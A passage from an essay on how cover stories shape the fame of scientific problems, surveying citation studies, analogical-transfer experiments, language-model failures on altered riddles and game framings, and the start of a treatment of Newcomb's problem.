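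Karpoff says it is "not a stretch" to connect Hardin with the American habit of regulating fishing by prescribing nets, boats and seasons. He credits Gordon and the economist Anthony Scott with the groundwork for a different approach, in which governments issue tradable fishing quotas or pollution permits. He also discusses critics who say Hardin's paper had the opposite influence and has served to justify private ownership and free markets.

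People can use Hardin's story to support either government control or private property, so it probably didn't determine which one they chose. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Tragedy of the Commons Revisited*, a policy paper subtitled "Politics vs. Private Property", introduces Hardin's article as one of the most powerful metaphors of the environmental problem. People who already preferred one solution could use the herdsman to explain why something had to be done, then recommend what they had wanted anyway. The story may have had more effect on which options both groups overlooked. Neither a ministry nor an advocate of private land had much reason to ask whether the herdsmen already had rules, and Nepal lost forest because its government failed to protect the rules that villagers already had.

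### The researchers it attracted

A defender of the story can point out that we know so much about real commons because Hardin made people argue about them. An archived encyclopedia article, *Tragedy of the commons*, quotes Frank van Laerhoven and Ostrom as observing that very few titles before 1968 contained "the commons", "common pool resources" or "common property". Hardin's paper named a subject that researchers in fisheries, forestry and anthropology had studied separately, and it gave them a claim worth disputing.

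Ostrom is the usual example, but she had studied a shared resource before Hardin's essay appeared. Her doctoral dissertation, finished in 1965, was about water users in southern California who organized to stop seawater from ruining the groundwater they all pumped. The biographical page *H. Scott Gordon* says that Gordon's 1954 article "deeply inspired" Ostrom and two of her colleagues at Indiana University, where he also taught. Hardin probably gave her a larger audience and a theory to argue against, but her interest in the question came from elsewhere.

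Feeny and colleagues found that surprisingly little careful empirical work followed Hardin's paper, and most of the volumes they cite as exceptions date from the second half of the 1980s, about two decades later. Meanwhile, some writers treated his conclusion as a scientific law, and the person behind a major education project for American zoologists wanted to make the paper required reading for "all human beings".

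Teachers still assign Hardin's paper, often with a reply to it. Ken Conca, who edits a widely used anthology on environmental politics, explained on a mailing list that later editions dropped Cox's essay to make room for Ostrom's main ideas. He noted that Cox's essay was valuable for covering the historical record of the English commons, "which Hardin ignored". Students who read the anthology learn from Ostrom that people can govern what they share, but they may still think the herdsmen's pasture was an English one.

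## Whether papers with stories are cited more

Hardin's essay is much better known than Gordon's article on fishing, and far more people have heard of the Byzantine generals than of interactive consistency. Lamport's explanation was that a story is the best way to attract attention to a problem. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, but a few works present the same problem with and without a story. Several researchers have also studied how a paper's style relates to its citation count.

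### Three pairs of works

For three of the famous problems, a reader can compare an early plain account with a later one that tells the story.

| | Agreement | Commons | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain account | Pease and colleagues, 1980 | Gordon, 1954 | Flood, 1952 |
| Account with the story | Lamport and colleagues, 1982 | Hardin, 1968 | Luce and Raiffa, 1957 |
| Where the plain account appeared | *Journal of the ACM* | *Journal of Political Economy* | A RAND research memorandum |
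| Where the story appeared | *ACM Transactions on Programming Languages and Systems* | *Science* | A book, *Games and Decisions* |
| Readers | Computer scientists, for both | Economists, then scientists of every kind | RAND's circle, then anyone learning game theory |
| What else was new in the later work | A simpler method, networks with missing links, practical advice | An argument for limiting births | A survey of the whole of game theory |

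In all three pairs the later work is better known, but the works differ in more than the story. Hardin wrote for a journal that scientists in every field read, and he wrote about population growth when many people were worried about it. Many scholars cite him to disagree, and a citation count does not separate those citations from ones that support him.

The comparison between Flood's memorandum and Luce and Raiffa's book is the least useful. Few people outside RAND would have seen the memorandum, and Flood's journal version came out in 1958, a year after the book. *Games and Decisions* also covers utility, bargaining, coalitions and voting, so many of the people who cite it have no interest in the prisoner's dilemma.

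The two papers on agreement make the fairest comparison because the same three people wrote both within about two years. But a reader might cite the second because its method is easier to follow, rather than for its story. Once people called the problem "Byzantine", anyone crediting its source would also tend to look for the paper with that word in its title. In that case the story would have moved citations from one paper to the other without drawing more attention to the problem.

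The story of the Byzantine generals may also have led readers to the plain paper, which won the 2005 Dijkstra Prize, and so increased its citations. Comparing the two papers' citations would then understate the story's effect, so the gap between them could be either too large or too small a measure of that effect.

### Narrative abstracts

Larger studies avoid some of these difficulties by comparing hundreds or thousands of papers. For *Narrative Style Influences Citation Frequency in Climate Change Science*, Hillier, Kelly and Klinger (2016) paid people online to read 732 abstracts published in 19 journals in 2009 or 2010. Seven readers judged each abstract on six elements of narrative. They noted whether it mentioned a particular time or place, used a narrator who said words like "we", or made an appeal or a recommendation. They also counted emotional or sensory words, conjunctions that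 marked cause, contrast or order, and phrases that linked a sentence to the one before.

Papers whose abstracts were more narrative had more citations. But an index that combines the six elements accounts for only 5% of the variation in citations, measured on a logarithmic scale so that a few very famous papers don't dominate the result. The journal's impact factor, roughly the average number of citations its recent articles receive, accounts for 37%. Adding the index, the year and the number of authors raises this to 41%, so the index adds at most about four percentage points.

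Journals with higher impact factors also tended to publish more narrative abstracts, which makes the effect of style hard to measure. If editors at leading journals simply prefer this style, some of the citations credited to it are due to the journals. But if the style helps papers get into those journals, adjusting for the journal removes part of the style's effect. Hillier and colleagues say their design couldn't test why narrative style and citations are correlated.

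The two elements of an abstract that most resemble a cover story, a mention of a time or place (*p* = 0.36) and a first-person narrator (*p* = 0.32), had no detectable effect on citations. Conjunctions had the strongest correlation with citations, at 0.21. A mathematical proof with no characters would score well on conjunctions, because it is full of words like "therefore" and "however".

*How can we boost the impact of publications?* (Freeling, Doubleday and Connell, 2019) found that highly cited articles in a small sample were more likely to have a setting and a narrator. The other study, which had a larger sample, found no such link, so the results conflict on the elements that matter most here.

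Veresoglou and Agathokleous (2026), in *On the makeup of high-impact reviews in ecology*, looked for narrative structure in 333 whole review articles published in ten leading journals in 2020. They used a program that scores text by counting kinds of words. Longer reviews and those in a more candid style had more citations, while those in the confident style typical of people with high status had fewer. Together these three features account for 1.9% of the variation in citations, and length alone accounts for more than half of that.

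Veresoglou and Agathokleous also divided each review into five parts and traced how its language changed from beginning to end. They expected the most cited reviews to set the scene mostly at the start and the finish. This pattern was more common in the most cited quarter of reviews than in the least cited quarter, but only when they left out one journal with unusually short articles (*p* = 0.032 without it, 0.086 with it). They also expected the best reviews to use words like "think" and "understand" more and more, but found no sign of this. Use of such words declined more often in highly cited reviews, but only when that journal was included.

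The program measures scene-setting by counting articles and prepositions, such as "the" and "of". That may be a reasonable way to compare reviews, but it would not distinguish a problem about five philosophers at a table from the same problem about five processes on a computer.

### Long abstracts, jargon and jokes

The evidence on whether short, simply worded abstracts attract more citations is mixed, though advice on scientific writing usually favours them. Weinberger, Evans and Allesina (2015), in *Ten Simple (Empirical) Rules for Writing Science*, analysed more than a million abstracts from eight disciplines. After adjusting for the journal, the paper's age, and the numbers of authors and references, they found that shorter abstracts and more common words were associated with fewer citations. They suggest that people search for papers to cite, and that search engines find long, specific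 abstracts more easily.

They also found that abstracts with words that are "easy to imagine" had more citations in every discipline, including mathematics. This is the closest their study comes to testing cover stories, since forks and spaghetti are easier to imagine than a shared resource. But all the effects were small. An abstract that differed from its journal's average by one standard deviation in any one feature had at most 4.6% more or 7.2% fewer citations.

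Retraction Watch's *Papers with simpler abstracts are cited more, study suggests* (2016) describes a study which found that common words in an abstract help very slightly. According to the study's model, doubling how common the typical word in an abstract is would raise citations by about 0.74%, which is less than one extra citation for a paper with 100. The model also gives a tiny advantage to shorter abstracts, whereas Weinberger and colleagues found a disadvantage.

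Jargon seems to reduce citations in some fields. Martínez and Mammola (2021), in *Specialized terminology reduces the number of citations of scientific papers*, studied 21,486 articles on caves, a subject shared by geologists, zoologists, anthropologists and others who don't have a common vocabulary. Articles with a larger share of jargon in the title and abstract had fewer citations. Noichl (2021), in *Jargon for Trouble*, tried a similar analysis on philosophy papers, and asked readers to check it because he had never used the method before. The simpler titles of more highly cited papers corresponded to about 0.92 extra citations after ten years, when the average paper had about 6.45. That would be a gain of roughly 14%, if the titles were the cause.

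A cover story can remove jargon and also create it. Hardly anyone outside the subject would understand "interactive consistency", and the story of the Byzantine generals replaced it with a scene that anyone can picture. But a biologist who sees "Byzantine fault tolerance" in a title won't know what it means unless he already knows the story.

Authors may also write differently about work they think is important. *Why the wording of your abstract affects how often you get cited* (2026), a blog post, discusses 136,615 papers published in *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS*. Papers with more promotional language in their abstracts had more citations, more readers and more media coverage. The post concludes that "the wording still moved the numbers", but scientists with a major discovery have good reason to call it major, and other scientists could have cited the paper for the discovery rather than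 the wording.

Research on funny titles shows one way to deal with this problem. Ten students and employees at a Canadian university rated 2,439 titles from ecology and evolution journals from 0 (completely serious) to 6 (extremely funny). "Nice Snake, Shame About the Legs" scored highest. Each extra point of humour went with about 4% fewer citations. But researchers also cited their own papers much less when the titles were funny. They know their own papers whatever the titles, so this suggests that they saved their jokes for papers they thought less important. Relative to these self-citations, total citations rose by 23% for each point of humour.

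The adjustment assumes that self-citations measure importance, but an author may also stop citing a paper because he has moved to another subject. With cover stories the bias would probably be in the opposite direction. Lamport gave a problem the story of the generals because he thought the problem was very important, so a simple comparison would attribute some of the effect of the problem's importance to the story.

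### A test on readers

Few researchers have assigned writing styles at random. In *Better Writing in Scientific Publications Builds Reader Confidence and Understanding* (2021), Freeling, Doubleday and colleagues rewrote abstracts on three topics (social anxiety, solar cells and populist politics) in four styles, and gave them at random to 170 third-year science students. The easiest style had a setting, a first-person narrator, 110 words and no acronyms. The hardest had no setting or narrator, 230 words and 15 acronyms. After each abstract, the students said how easy it was to read and how confident they were that they had understood it, then answered two multiple-choice questions about it.

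| Style | Ease of reading | Confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 66% | 62% | 58% |
| Easy | 59% | 58% | 39% |
| Hard | 52% | 55% | 41% |
| Hardest | 44% | 49% | 48% |

Freeling and colleagues conclude that accessible writing improves understanding, and the easiest style produced the most correct answers. But students who read the two middle styles felt more confident than those who read the hardest, yet answered fewer questions correctly than they did. An easier style can evidently make readers more confident without helping them understand. A story could have the same effect, and a reader who enjoyed the dining philosophers might cite the problem without having followed the solution. The experiment didn't measure citations, though, and it changed so many features at once that nobody can tell what the setting or the narrator contributed.

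### Why style is a poor guide to cover stories

None of these studies compared problems with and without a cover story. The papers they examined are mostly reports of observations or experiments, and a narrative abstract still describes the paper's actual subject, such as melting ice. A cover story replaces the subject with another one. It also gives people a short name for the problem and something they can tell students in a few minutes, neither of which has much to do with the number of conjunctions in an abstract.

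Most of the benefit of stories may also go to a few papers, and these methods would mostly miss it. Suppose a story multiplies the citations of one paper in a hundred by ten and does nothing for the rest. If the papers would otherwise have been cited equally, their average citations rise by 9%. But on a logarithmic scale, the average rises only as much as if every paper had gained 2.3%. A researcher could easily dismiss that as a trivial effect of style, even though the story made one of the papers famous.

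Success can also take longer than these studies allow. Hillier and colleagues counted citations about six years after publication, but the great majority of the work on the prisoner's dilemma came more than six years after Tucker told his story to the psychologists at Stanford.

### Stories that didn't catch on

People who judge stories by the famous ones will overestimate their effect because of *survivorship bias*, the error of drawing conclusions only from the cases that lasted. Suppose researchers published 1,000 small problems, 200 with a story and 800 without, and 2% of each kind became famous. Stories would make no difference to fame, but someone who collected only famous stories would find four successes and no failures, and might conclude that stories work very well. To find the mistake, they would have to count the 196 forgotten stories and the 800 problems without stories, 16 of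 which became famous.

Some problems have become well known without a story. In 1985, Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that if messages can take any length of time, no deterministic method can guarantee that computers will reach agreement when even one of them may stop working. They presented this as a theorem about processes, and it is among the best-known results in distributed computing.

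Even Lamport had a story that failed. In the 1990s he presented Paxos, an algorithm that lets computers agree when some of them stop working, as the lost parliamentary procedure of a Greek island, and he later said that readers found the parable distracting. In 2001 he explained the algorithm again without the Greeks, but kept the name Paxos.

The cigarette smokers problem is much like the dining philosophers problem but never became nearly as famous. Suhas Patil, a computer scientist at MIT, posed it in 1971. Three smokers at a table each need tobacco, paper and a match to smoke, but each has an endless supply of only one. An agent puts two different items on the table, and the smoker who has the third should take them, smoke, and signal the agent to put out two more.

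The obvious program can deadlock. Suppose the agent puts out tobacco and paper, so the smoker with the matches should go next. The smoker with the paper needs tobacco and a match. If he reaches first, he picks up the tobacco and waits for a match that never comes, while the smoker with the matches waits for the tobacco.

Patil used the problem to argue that semaphores, the signals Dijkstra had invented for coordinating processes, couldn't handle every case. David Parnas replied in 1975 with a solution that used arrays of semaphores, which Patil had not allowed. The smokers problem had people round a table, scarce objects and a deadlock, so those features were not enough to make a problem famous. The dispute over allowed tools may have put teachers off, since students have to learn some rather arbitrary rules before the puzzle becomes hard.

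John Trono's Santa Claus problem (1994) has an even more memorable cast. Santa sleeps until either all nine of his reindeer are back from their holidays or three of his ten elves want help, and he sees to the reindeer first if both groups are waiting. Some programmers know it as an exercise, but it is much less well known than the philosophers' story. The story about Bill and Rose's caps has the same formal structure as the prisoners' story, so its mathematics can't be the reason fewer people know it. The prisoners' story was told much earlier, and when an encyclopedia told the story of the caps, it was to explain a game that already had a name.

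These stories are only relative failures, because textbooks and websites still describe them and people can find them by searching. A story that failed completely would survive only in an old technical report or conference volume, and somebody would have to read through the whole collection to find it.

### How to find out

To test whether papers with stories are cited more, a researcher could list every paper at one distributed computing conference from, say, 1980 to 2000 that introduced a new problem, including problems that nobody took up. People who hadn't seen the citation counts could mark which papers had a cover story, and the researcher could then compare citations among papers from the same year and, where possible, by the same author. This would remove survivorship bias, but not the bias that arises when authors give their best problems a story.

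Only random assignment would deal with that. Authors with a new problem could write two versions of their paper, one plain and one with a story, with the same theorems and about the same length, and the journal would toss a coin to decide which to publish. Authors who were proud of their story might refuse to take part, and readers could invent a story for a plain paper, as Hoare did when he renamed Dijkstra's diners. The researcher should therefore compare the papers by the version assigned in the coin toss, whatever people called the problem later.

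The number of papers needed to detect an effect depends on how much a story raises citations. Suppose the natural logarithm of citation counts has a standard deviation of 1, which is realistic for papers from one field and year. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% level, a study would need about 33 papers in each group if a story doubled citations. It would need about 6,600 in each if a story raised citations by 5%, the size of the larger effects that Weinberger and colleagues found.

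If stories help as much as Lamport believed, a single journal could therefore run the experiment in a few years. But if they help only a few papers, and help those enormously, 33 papers in each group would be far too few, and the researcher would have to follow thousands of papers for decades and count how many of each kind became famous.

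## Whether people and language models see the structure behind the story

A story that draws people to a problem is more useful if they also recognize the problem when it comes up without the story. Psychologists test this by teaching people the solution to a problem in one story and then giving them a similar problem in another. They call it *transfer* when people use what they learned on the second problem.

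### The general and the tumour

*Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) used a medical puzzle invented by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons can't remove. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weak rays affect neither. The best solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that only the tumour gets the full dose.

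Some students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but they are mined. Small groups of soldiers can pass safely, while a large force would set off the mines. The general sends small groups along different roads, and they reach the fortress at the same time.

In the second of five experiments, students could look back at the story and knew that it might contain a hint. Of those who read about the fortress, 76% proposed rays from several directions, compared with 8% of those who read no story. A third group read about a general who divides his army in the same way but to solve a different kind of problem, how to put on a parade that the whole country can see. Only 49% of them found the solution.

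In the fourth experiment, students memorized three stories, with the fortress story second, for what they were told was a memory test. They then tried to solve the tumour problem. Eleven of the 12 who were told that one of the stories might help found the solution, but only three of the 15 who got no hint did. Two of those three gave incomplete versions and said they hadn't thought of using the stories, so perhaps only one student noticed the connection unaided. The two groups remembered the fortress story equally well, but most students without the hint didn't think to apply it to the tumour.

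The experiment was small, but Bauernschmidt repeated the comparison in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and again found that people did significantly better with a hint. Gick and Holyoak's last experiment left out the two irrelevant stories. This time 41% of the students who read about the fortress first solved the problem without a hint, and another 35% solved it after one. Students who had already struggled with the tumour problem before they read about the fortress were no more likely to see the connection.

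A helpful story can also keep people from thinking of other solutions. In the second experiment, 28% of the students without a story suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with 2% of those who had read about the fortress. One participant in an earlier experiment said he liked his first solution "so much that it's hard to come up with any others."

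People can also carry over a bad idea. In the third experiment, students had to work out how the general might take the fortress. Many suggested sending small groups down one road in succession, and 42% of those students went on to suggest spreading the rays out over time, compared with 14% of the others. The plan works for soldiers because they can gather outside the fortress, but rays spread out over time would do as much harm to the healthy tissue as to the tumour.

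### Two stories are better than one

Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer*, tried to get people to draw the general principle out of a single story by asking them to summarize it, stating the principle for them, or giving them a diagram of it. None of these helped much. People did much better on the tumour problem after reading two stories with the same solution and describing what the stories had in common. Those who described the shared principle well were the most likely to use it.

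Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) found that people benefited most from this method when the instructions made them compare the two stories, and that the benefit could disappear if the new problem came later and in a different setting.

If the same holds for games, someone who knows only the prisoners' story will often fail to see a prisoner's dilemma in a trade between strangers, and someone who has asked what that story has in common with the trade of caps will be more likely to see it. These experiments didn't use games, though, and the fortress and the tumour are not isomorphic problems. The mines threaten the army, while the rays threaten the tissue around the tumour, and nothing in the patient corresponds to the roads. People might have seen the connection more easily if the match had been exact.

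### Disks and monsters

Researchers have tested exact matches with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a set of disks of different sizes. The player rearranges the disks by moving one at a time from the top of a pile, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.

John Hayes and Herbert Simon disguised the puzzle as stories about monsters. In one version, three monsters of different sizes pass globes to one another until each has the globe that suits its size. A monster with two globes may pass on only the larger, and may not pass a globe to a monster that holds a larger one. In another version, the monsters keep their globes and make them grow or shrink. If two globes are the same size, only the larger monster may change its globe, and no monster may change a globe to the size of one that a larger monster holds.

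| | Tower of Hanoi | Monsters pass globes | Monsters change globes |
|---|---|---|---|
| In place of the disks | Disks | Globes | Monsters |
| In place of the pegs | Pegs | Monsters | Globe sizes |
| Average time to solve | Under 2 minutes | 14 minutes | Half an hour |

Lewis (1992) compiled the times in *Why are Situations Hard* from more than one earlier experiment. They agree with the largest difference that Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon found in 1985, when the hardest version took up to 16 times as long as the version with disks. Every version has the same possible positions and the same legal moves between them, so the puzzle's length and complexity can't explain the difference.

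Kotovsky and Kushmerick (1991), in *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty*, attribute the difference in difficulty between versions to the load on memory. A person who wants to change a globe has to imagine its new size, remember it, and compare it with the globes other monsters are holding, while also remembering an unfamiliar rule. This leaves no room in memory to plan even two moves ahead. People spend most of their time making slow moves that leave them no closer to the solution than when they began. Once practice has made the rules easy to apply, they finish in about a minute, almost equally fast in every version.

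Lewis puts more weight on what people expect of objects. Nobody tries to pull a disk out from under another, and a large disk on a small one is visibly against the rules. People playing with disks therefore hardly have to think about the rules, but they have to remember the monsters' rules, which are arbitrary. Globes that change size are harder still, because real objects don't do that. *Thinking With a Mouse* supports the general idea that people can do part of the work outside their heads. It reports that people who moved the pieces on a computer screen solved the globe-changing version in half the time that others took with pencil and paper.

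The forks in the dining philosophers problem probably help students in the same way as the disks, because nobody has to memorize the rule that two people can't use a fork at once. A story about two programs that can open a file at the same time but mustn't would have the same structure, but students would have one more rule to remember.

Practice on one version of a problem doesn't immediately carry over to another. In *A Study of Transfer Between Isomorphs of the Tower of Hanoi Problem*, Nayigizente and Richard (2000) trained people on a version in which things move, then gave them versions in which things change size. The training made no difference on the first attempt at the new problem, and its effect appeared only on the third. People seem to have had to work out again, in the new story, which part of the problem to deal with first.

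### Vowels and beer

The English psychologist Peter Wason devised a task in the 1960s that most people get wrong. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. People have to say which cards they would need to turn over to test the rule.

The answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. The 4 is irrelevant, since the rule allows a consonant to have an even number on its other side. Typically only about one person in ten gets this right, and many choose the 4.

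In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students in Florida the same task with a familiar rule. The students imagined they were police officers checking that anyone who drank beer was over 19. The four cards stood for people and showed "beer", "Coke", "16" and "22". Almost three-quarters of the students correctly chose the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, but none of the students solved the version with letters and numbers.

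Familiarity is at most part of the explanation, because people also do well with a rule that has no story but is clearly about permission. In 1985, Patricia Cheng and Holyoak reported that 61% of people solved a version with the rule that anyone who wants to take action A must first satisfy precondition P, compared with 19% for an ordinary version with cards. The beer story seems to help because people already know how to check whether somebody is breaking a rule of this kind.

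The two tasks also differ in that the students with letters have to find out whether a statement is true, while the imaginary police officers take the law for granted and look for people who break it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from an easier question rather than a better story. Making a story sound more natural in order to clarify a problem often changes the problem too.

### Cups, symbols and a burnt pizza

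Teachers have an interest in whether students should first meet an idea in a story or in plain symbols. In 2008 Jennifer Kaminski, Vladimir Sloutsky and Andrew Heckler published an experiment in *Science* whose results strongly favored symbols. Ohio State University's *Concrete Examples Don't Help Students Learn Math, Study Finds* (2008) reported that students who had learned from concrete examples couldn't apply their knowledge to new situations, and quoted Sloutsky as saying that the findings "cast doubt on a long-standing belief in education."

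The students learned to add numbers and keep only the remainder after division by 3, so that 2 + 2 makes 1 and 1 + 2 makes 0. One group learned this with cups of liquid that were one-third full, two-thirds full or full. Two cups that were two-thirds full made one full cup with one-third left over, and the answer was the one-third. Another group learned rules for combining a flag, a square and a circle. Both groups then had to work out a new game with a ladybird, a vase and a book, after hearing that its rules were like those they had just learned.

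Two later experiments used much of the same material. The table shows average percentage scores on the new game and on a more concrete problem about pizzas or tennis balls.

| Experiment | Taught with | New game | Concrete problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaminski and colleagues, 2008 | Symbols | 76 | |
| | Cups | 44 | |
| De Bock and colleagues, 2011 | Symbols | 75 | 73 |
| | Cups | 50 | 84 |
| Trninic and colleagues, 2019 | Symbols | 78 | 90 |
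| | Cups | 73 | 95 |

De Bock, Deprez and colleagues (2011), in *Abstract or Concrete Examples in Learning Mathematics?*, pointed out that the ladybird, vase and book are as arbitrary as the flag, square and circle, so the students who learned from symbols had taken a test that resembled their lesson. When De Bock and colleagues tested students on a pizza cut into thirds, those who had learned with cups did better, which means each group was best at problems like the ones it had learned from.

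Trninic, Kapur and Sinha (2019), in *The Disappearing “Advantages of Abstract Examples in Learning Math”*, thought the story about the cups was bad. In remainder arithmetic, one-third and two-thirds should add up to nothing, but the students had to answer "a full cup" and then accept that two full cups make one full cup. Trninic and colleagues used an empty cup instead. They also objected to the other cover stories, which included a pizzeria whose cook burns a fixed part of every order. The students with cups had played employees of a detergent company, while those with symbols had played archaeologists deciphering an ancient civilization. The archaeologists' story is closer to the new game from a foreign country. In the new experiment, every story was about a children's game from another country.

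After these changes, the advantage of symbols on the new game shrank to only five points, which could easily be chance. The students with cups also learned the original rules far better, averaging 95% against 70% for the students with symbols. On a last test, which used ordinary numbers and remainders after division by 5, the students with cups scored 78% against 70%. That difference was significant only when Trninic and colleagues left out a few extreme scores.

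Trninic and colleagues changed the cups and the stories together, so their experiment can't show which change mattered. They suspect it was the empty cup. If they're right, the original students struggled because they learned something false about the mathematics from their story, just as a reader of Hardin can come away believing that a common pasture has no owners. The dispute is also partly about what "concrete" and "abstract" mean. *Towards a taxonomy of concreteness and abstraction in mathematics education* (2025) notes that "concrete" can mean familiar, tangible or specific, and "abstract" can mean meaningless, ideal or universal. The cups are tangible, but because they behave strangely, they are no more familiar than a flag and a circle.

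### Why famous problems are hard to use on language models

Gick and Holyoak asked their students whether they already knew the solution to the tumour problem, and left out the data of one who did. Researchers can't rely on asking a language model the same question, because a model's answers about its training text are not reliable evidence of what was in it. Developers train language models on so much text that it almost certainly includes the famous toy problems and their standard answers, and they seldom publish that text.

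A correct answer to a famous problem could therefore come from reasoning or from recall. A tester can tell which by keeping the story and changing the structure. Suppose a prisoner who confesses alone goes free while his partner gets ten years, two who confess get five years each, and two who stay silent get one year each. The tester could then add that a confession will also reveal an old burglary, which carries six more years.

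| Partner's choice | Stay silent | Confess, usual story | Confess, with the burglary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 1 year | 0 years | 6 years |
| Confesses | 10 years | 5 years | 11 years |

In the burglary version, a prisoner who wants the shortest sentence should stay silent whatever his partner does. If a model still recommends confessing, the tester can tell that it followed the story instead of the prison terms. Under the usual terms, confessing is the correct answer, so the tester would not have noticed the mistake.

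A tester can also keep the structure and change the story, as the psychologists did with the monsters. This removes the familiar wording, but even if a model solves the new version, its training data may have included a similar one. The trade of caps would be a poor choice because it is in a well-known encyclopedia.

### Altered riddles

In an old riddle, a boy and his father are in a car crash. The father dies, and the surgeon at the hospital says, "I can't operate, he's my son." The surgeon is the boy's mother. In *Pitfalls of large language models in medical ethics reasoning*, Soffer and colleagues (2025) changed the riddle to state that the surgeon was the boy's father. Some models still answered that the surgeon must be his mother. The researchers also changed a case in which parents refuse a blood transfusion for their child on religious grounds, stating that the parents had already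 agreed to it. Many models still discussed whether to override the refusal.

Yan and colleagues (2025) tested the same weakness more widely in *Recitation over Reasoning*, using simple problems with one condition changed. They reported that changing a single phrase could reduce the performance of leading models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, by 60% on primary-school-level problems. Both models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, but this did not reliably keep them from giving the familiar answer.

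Mathematics problems produce a similar but smaller effect. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang et al., 2025) altered 279 hard competition problems so that the original method no longer worked. Accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points for o1-mini and 13 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Some models applied the method they had learned without checking whether it still worked, much as Gick and Holyoak's students proposed sending rays in instalments because the general had sent soldiers that way.

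Altered riddles exaggerate a model's weakness if the model treats the change as the asker's mistake. Similarly, when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people say two, though they know it was Noah. Assuming a mistake is a weaker excuse for a wrong answer when the surgeon is explicitly described as the father, and weaker still in medicine, because a doctor who describes an unusual patient needs advice about that patient.

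### The same game under different stories

Language models also choose differently when a game's story changes but its payoffs stay the same. *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure versus contextual framing* (Lorè and Heydari, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 on four two-player games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Each game came in several settings, such as a meeting of heads of state, a deal between companies, and a conversation between friends. GPT-3.5 responded strongly to the setting and was poor at strategy. GPT-4's choices depended more on the payoffs than on the setting, but it distinguished only roughly between the games. LLaMa-2 distinguished them more finely but also responded to the setting.

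Robinson and Burden (2025), in *Framing the Game*, used a program to generate many stories for the same underlying game. Language models' choices varied a good deal from story to story, and the variation was largely predictable from features of the stories.

Neither result proves that a model has missed the structure. People also cooperate more when an experimenter gives the game a friendlier name, and a model might reasonably assume that two friends care about each other's results, which would change the payoffs. A better test would start by asking the model which option earns a player more points whatever the other player does. The right answer is the same under every story. A model that answers correctly each time has seen the structure, even if it still chooses to cooperate with friends.

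Human and machine results look more alike on Wason's cards. In a study first released in 2022, Dasgupta and colleagues found that large language models of that time, like people, did better with a realistic rule than with an arbitrary one. The causes may differ, though. The models' training data presumably contained far more text about drinking ages than about vowels on the backs of cards, and some of it may have been about Wason's task itself.

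Holyoak returned to the general and the tumour with Taylor Webb and Hongjing Lu in *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2023). GPT-3 did not propose the converging rays when it had only the medical problem, but it did after reading the fortress story. Its failure without the story is weak evidence that it was not simply recalling the solution, which psychology textbooks have described for decades. The evidence is weak because the story could also have made a memorized answer more likely.

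### Questions like Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem belongs to a family of puzzles in which a person's choice is evidence about what somebody else has already predicted or decided. Another example is a prisoner's dilemma between a program and an exact copy of itself. In *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) wrote questions about many such situations to find out how language models reason about them.

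They separated two kinds of question. Some test ability and have an undisputed answer, such as what a particular theory recommends in a given case. Others ask for an attitude, where experts disagree about the right choice. This avoids the difficulty with friends and heads of state, since a model that chooses an unpopular option may still understand the problem perfectly.

Models from several companies differed considerably in their attitudes. Those that did better on the ability questions leaned more towards *evidential decision theory*, the view that people should choose the option that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Each model's attitudes were fairly consistent across types of question. If the models had only been matching each story to the most similar famous one, their attitudes would probably have varied more. But a model could also have picked up a general leaning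 from what philosophers and their readers have written about Newcomb's problem, and applied it wherever the wording suggested a predictor.

### What the results mean for newer models

The failures on altered problems come from models that were available by early 2025, and some of the results on games are older. Models that reasoned step by step were generally better at strategy and mathematics than their predecessors, but familiar wording still led them to wrong answers. Developers have since released several generations of much stronger models, so a mistake by o1 in spring 2025 is not evidence that a model from autumn 2026 would make the same one.

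A success by a newer model on the same questions would also prove little. The altered riddles are now on the web, often with an explanation of the trap, so later training text may include them. A model that correctly identifies the surgeon as the father may have memorized the altered riddle. A fair test of a new model needs newly altered riddles, kept private until the test is over, and some unaltered ones. Without the unaltered riddles, a model that had learned to expect a trick in every familiar story would get full marks, even though it would wrongly say that the surgeon in the original riddle is a man.

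## Named puzzles about artificial agents

Newcomb's problem began as a puzzle about a person and a being who can predict what that person will do. Researchers who work on artificial agents took it up partly because anyone can often predict what a program will do by running a copy of it. The same researchers discuss the smoking lesion, the paperclip maximizer and embedded agency. Of these four, only embedded agency has no definite formal structure behind its story.

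### A thousand dollars and a million

The player in Newcomb's problem faces two boxes. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) describes one as transparent, with $1,000 inside, and the other as opaque, with either $1 million or nothing. The player may take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor has already guessed the player's choice. If it expected the player to take only the opaque box, it put the $1 million inside, and if it expected the player to take both, it left that box empty.

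*Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969), by the philosopher Robert Nozick, introduced Newcomb's problem to philosophy. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), a Californian physicist named William Newcomb thought of the problem, and Nozick heard it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party. Nozick later called the party "the most consequential party I have attended". The *Journal of Philosophy* described what followed his article as "Newcombmania".

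Suppose the predictor is right with probability *p*, whichever choice the player makes. A player who takes one box can expect, on average,

1,000,000*p* dollars,

and a player who takes both can expect

1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − *p*) dollars.

These amounts are equal when 2,000,000*p* = 1,001,000, or *p* = 0.5005. They are *conditional* expected values because each is what a player can expect given the choice he made.

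| Predictor's accuracy | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
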